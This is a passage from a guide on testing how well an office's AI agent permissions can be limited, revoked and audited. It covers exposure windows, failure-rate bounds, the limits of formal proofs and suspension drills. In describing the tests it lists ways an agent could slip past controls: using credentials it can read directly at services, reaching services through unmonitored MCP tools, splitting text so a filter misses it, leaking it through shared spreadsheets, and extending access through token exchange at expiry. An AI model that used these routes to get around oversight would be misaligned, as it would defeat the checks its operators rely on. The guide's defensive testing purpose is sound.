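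The test of alternative support has no correct result until the office chooses a rule, because System R's rule and VERA's can give different results for the chart agent. The tester should then withdraw the partner's grant too, and both agents must stop once it is withdrawn.

For a revocation after approval, the evidence should come from the mail server's own log, not from the agent's host.

The accountant's grant doesn't let the assistant pass on the right to send, so the system should refuse the sub-agent's request without asking anyone. Other requests for wider scope may depend on a person's approval, so the tester has to test that person too. NIST's *Back to the Future* compares careless approval of agents' requests to attacks that flood someone with sign-in prompts until they accept one. The tester can mix a few bad requests into a normal day's good ones to see whether the accountant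 notices them. After a legitimate increase in scope, the tester should also check that the extra scope ends with the step that needed it.

The pooling test should cover more than one outgoing route, because an assistant that can't email an outsider might still be able to write the marked sentence into a spreadsheet already shared with one. The tester should also send the sentence in two halves, in case a filter recognizes only the whole. Budgets can fail when use is split between agents, so the tester should have the assistant and sub-agent read 200 messages between them and check that the service refuses the next one to either. In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined permissions and enforcement at the moment of action as the main unresolved gaps, so a buyer should expect problems with these controls.

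If the bank can't confirm that the payment has stopped, the system should return the verdict that Zhu and Wang call indeterminate and alert a person. A system that does this passes the test of honest reporting, but the payment's outcome is still unknown, so the tester can't count it as stopped by the revocation.

To find ways around the check, the tester should look for credentials in every file and setting the assistant can read, then try each credential directly at the service that issued it. The search should cover local MCP servers and a newly added tool that nobody has connected to the checking program, since the office will probably add such a tool one day.

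### What to record

Suppose the accountant orders a revocation at 10:00:00, and the authorization server confirms it four seconds later. The mail service accepts the last read request at 10:03:40, and an email it had accepted earlier leaves the queue at 10:07:15. The exposure window, from the order to the last accepted read, is 3 minutes and 40 seconds. The tester should record all four times, with every clock set to the same source.

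Requests may still succeed after the first refusal, as with Google's deleted keys, so the script has to keep trying until long after the last success. With one request every three seconds, the tester can locate the end of the window to within about three seconds.

A system that refuses everything would also have a short exposure window. The tester should run the office's ordinary jobs, including awkward ones such as a late invoice, and count how often the controls wrongly stop them. These should include other people's jobs, because ending the accountant's task shouldn't interrupt the partner's. Running the same jobs without the controls shows which would have failed anyway.

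Some trials will end without a clear result, for example because a log is missing or a service doesn't reply. Suppose that in 300 trials, the service correctly refuses 280 requests and accepts none, and the results of the other 20 are unclear. Reporting "no failures" would hide the possibility that all 20 were failures, a failure rate of 6.7%. The report should give all three numbers, and the tester should find out why the 20 were unclear, because a fault that lets a forbidden action through may also lose its log entry.

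The office should set its limits before it sees any results. It might require that the mail service stop accepting requests under a revoked permission within five minutes of the revocation, and that the controls wrongly stop at most two of 100 ordinary jobs. If too many trials are inconclusive to tell whether the system met these limits, the office doesn't yet have grounds to accept it.

### What 300 clean trials prove

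Suppose a control fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true failure rate were above 1%, a tester would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because an office that revokes 1,000 permissions a year could have ten failures a year.

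The calculation also requires 300 independent trials. If the tester revokes ten grants and sends 30 requests after each revocation, those 30 requests probably reach the same servers with the same stored data. In the worst case, all 30 succeed or fail together, which leaves only ten independent trials and an upper bound of 26%. Using a new grant, token and revocation for each trial would be slower but more informative.

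Even a correct bound applies only to the conditions in the test. For example, a fault might let an agent extend its access by exchanging a token in the last second of the token's one-hour lifetime. If the tester makes each exchange at a random moment, 300 trials have only an 8% chance of hitting that second at least once. The system would probably pass, and the 1% bound would be correct for exchanges at random moments. But an attacker who knew about the fault would wait for the last second and succeed every time.

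Random trials can estimate reliability under ordinary conditions, but the tester also has to look for the worst conditions, such as the seconds around a permission's expiry, a restart during a revocation, an unreachable issuer, or two requests that arrive together. Someone who knows the design should try to break it, and should be free to change tactics after each attempt. Even if every attempt fails, the results cannot be used to calculate a limit on what a better attacker could do.

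### What a formal proof leaves to check

A proof can cover conditions that no tester thought of. Ibrahim and Li's proof about delegation graphs, for example, applies to every arrangement of delegations in their model, including one that an attacker has chosen. But it applies to a real office only if the office meets the proof's assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Check on site |
| --- | --- | --- |
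| Every protected action goes through the check | a tool has its own key or network connection | try to reach each service without the checking program |
| Issuers are honest | an intruder or careless administrator creates a valid token that is too broad | see who can issue tokens, and request one that the policy forbids |
| The list of services is complete | someone added a payment service last month | compare the list with network records, bills and the issuers' lists |
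| The program matches the model | the proof covers the rules but not the code, or an older version of it | find out what the proof covers, and rerun the tests after each update |

A missing service is especially easy to overlook. Suppose the office registers nine of its ten services and gets a proof that none of the nine can act under a revoked grant. Even though the proof is correct, the tenth service can still send a payment under a revoked grant. A proof also doesn't check whether the grant itself is right. If the accountant's grant had mistakenly allowed email to anyone, a system that enforced it perfectly would still allow those emails.

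Proofs and tests work best on different parts of the system. A proof suits the rule that compares a request with a chain of grants, because that rule has too many possible inputs to test them all. The office's network determines whether a forgotten tool can reach the bank, and a test as simple as a single connection attempt can reveal a mistake there.

### Who can order a revocation

The accountant should be able to end any task they started. But they may be ill, on holiday or locked out by an intruder, so someone else must always be on call who can suspend any agent in the office without first asking whoever granted the permission. That person needs working access to every issuer in the inventory, and this access can't depend on the systems under suspicion. If an intruder controls the office's Google accounts, an administrator who signs in everywhere through Google may be unable to help.

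Suspending an agent should be easier than restoring it. One person on call can suspend it on suspicion, while restoring it could require a second person who has looked at what happened. A monitoring program can also suspend an agent, but shouldn't be able to delete the agent's grants, since an attacker might trigger the program.

A drill shows whether these arrangements work. The owner could announce on a Friday evening, without warning, that the assistant may be compromised and that the accountant is unreachable. The person on call then has to find the assistant's grants, suspend them, check for queued emails and payments, and confirm at each service that a test request fails. The drill should run on a test copy of the assistant or at a time when an interruption would do little harm. It should end by restoring the legitimate work, because staff who fear they can't restart the reports may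 hesitate in a real emergency.

The delay before someone revokes access may matter more than the delay before the revocation takes effect. Suppose it takes four hours to reach someone who can revoke access, and tokens last an hour. An intruder could have up to five hours. Cutting the token lifetime to five minutes would still leave up to four hours and five minutes, but reaching someone within ten minutes would cut the total to an hour and ten minutes, even with one-hour tokens.

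Later drills can add a complication, such as an issuer that doesn't respond or a service missing from the inventory. The office should repeat the drill when it changes the person on call, adds a service or moves to a new MCP revision. It should count the drill as finished only when the services reject the test requests.
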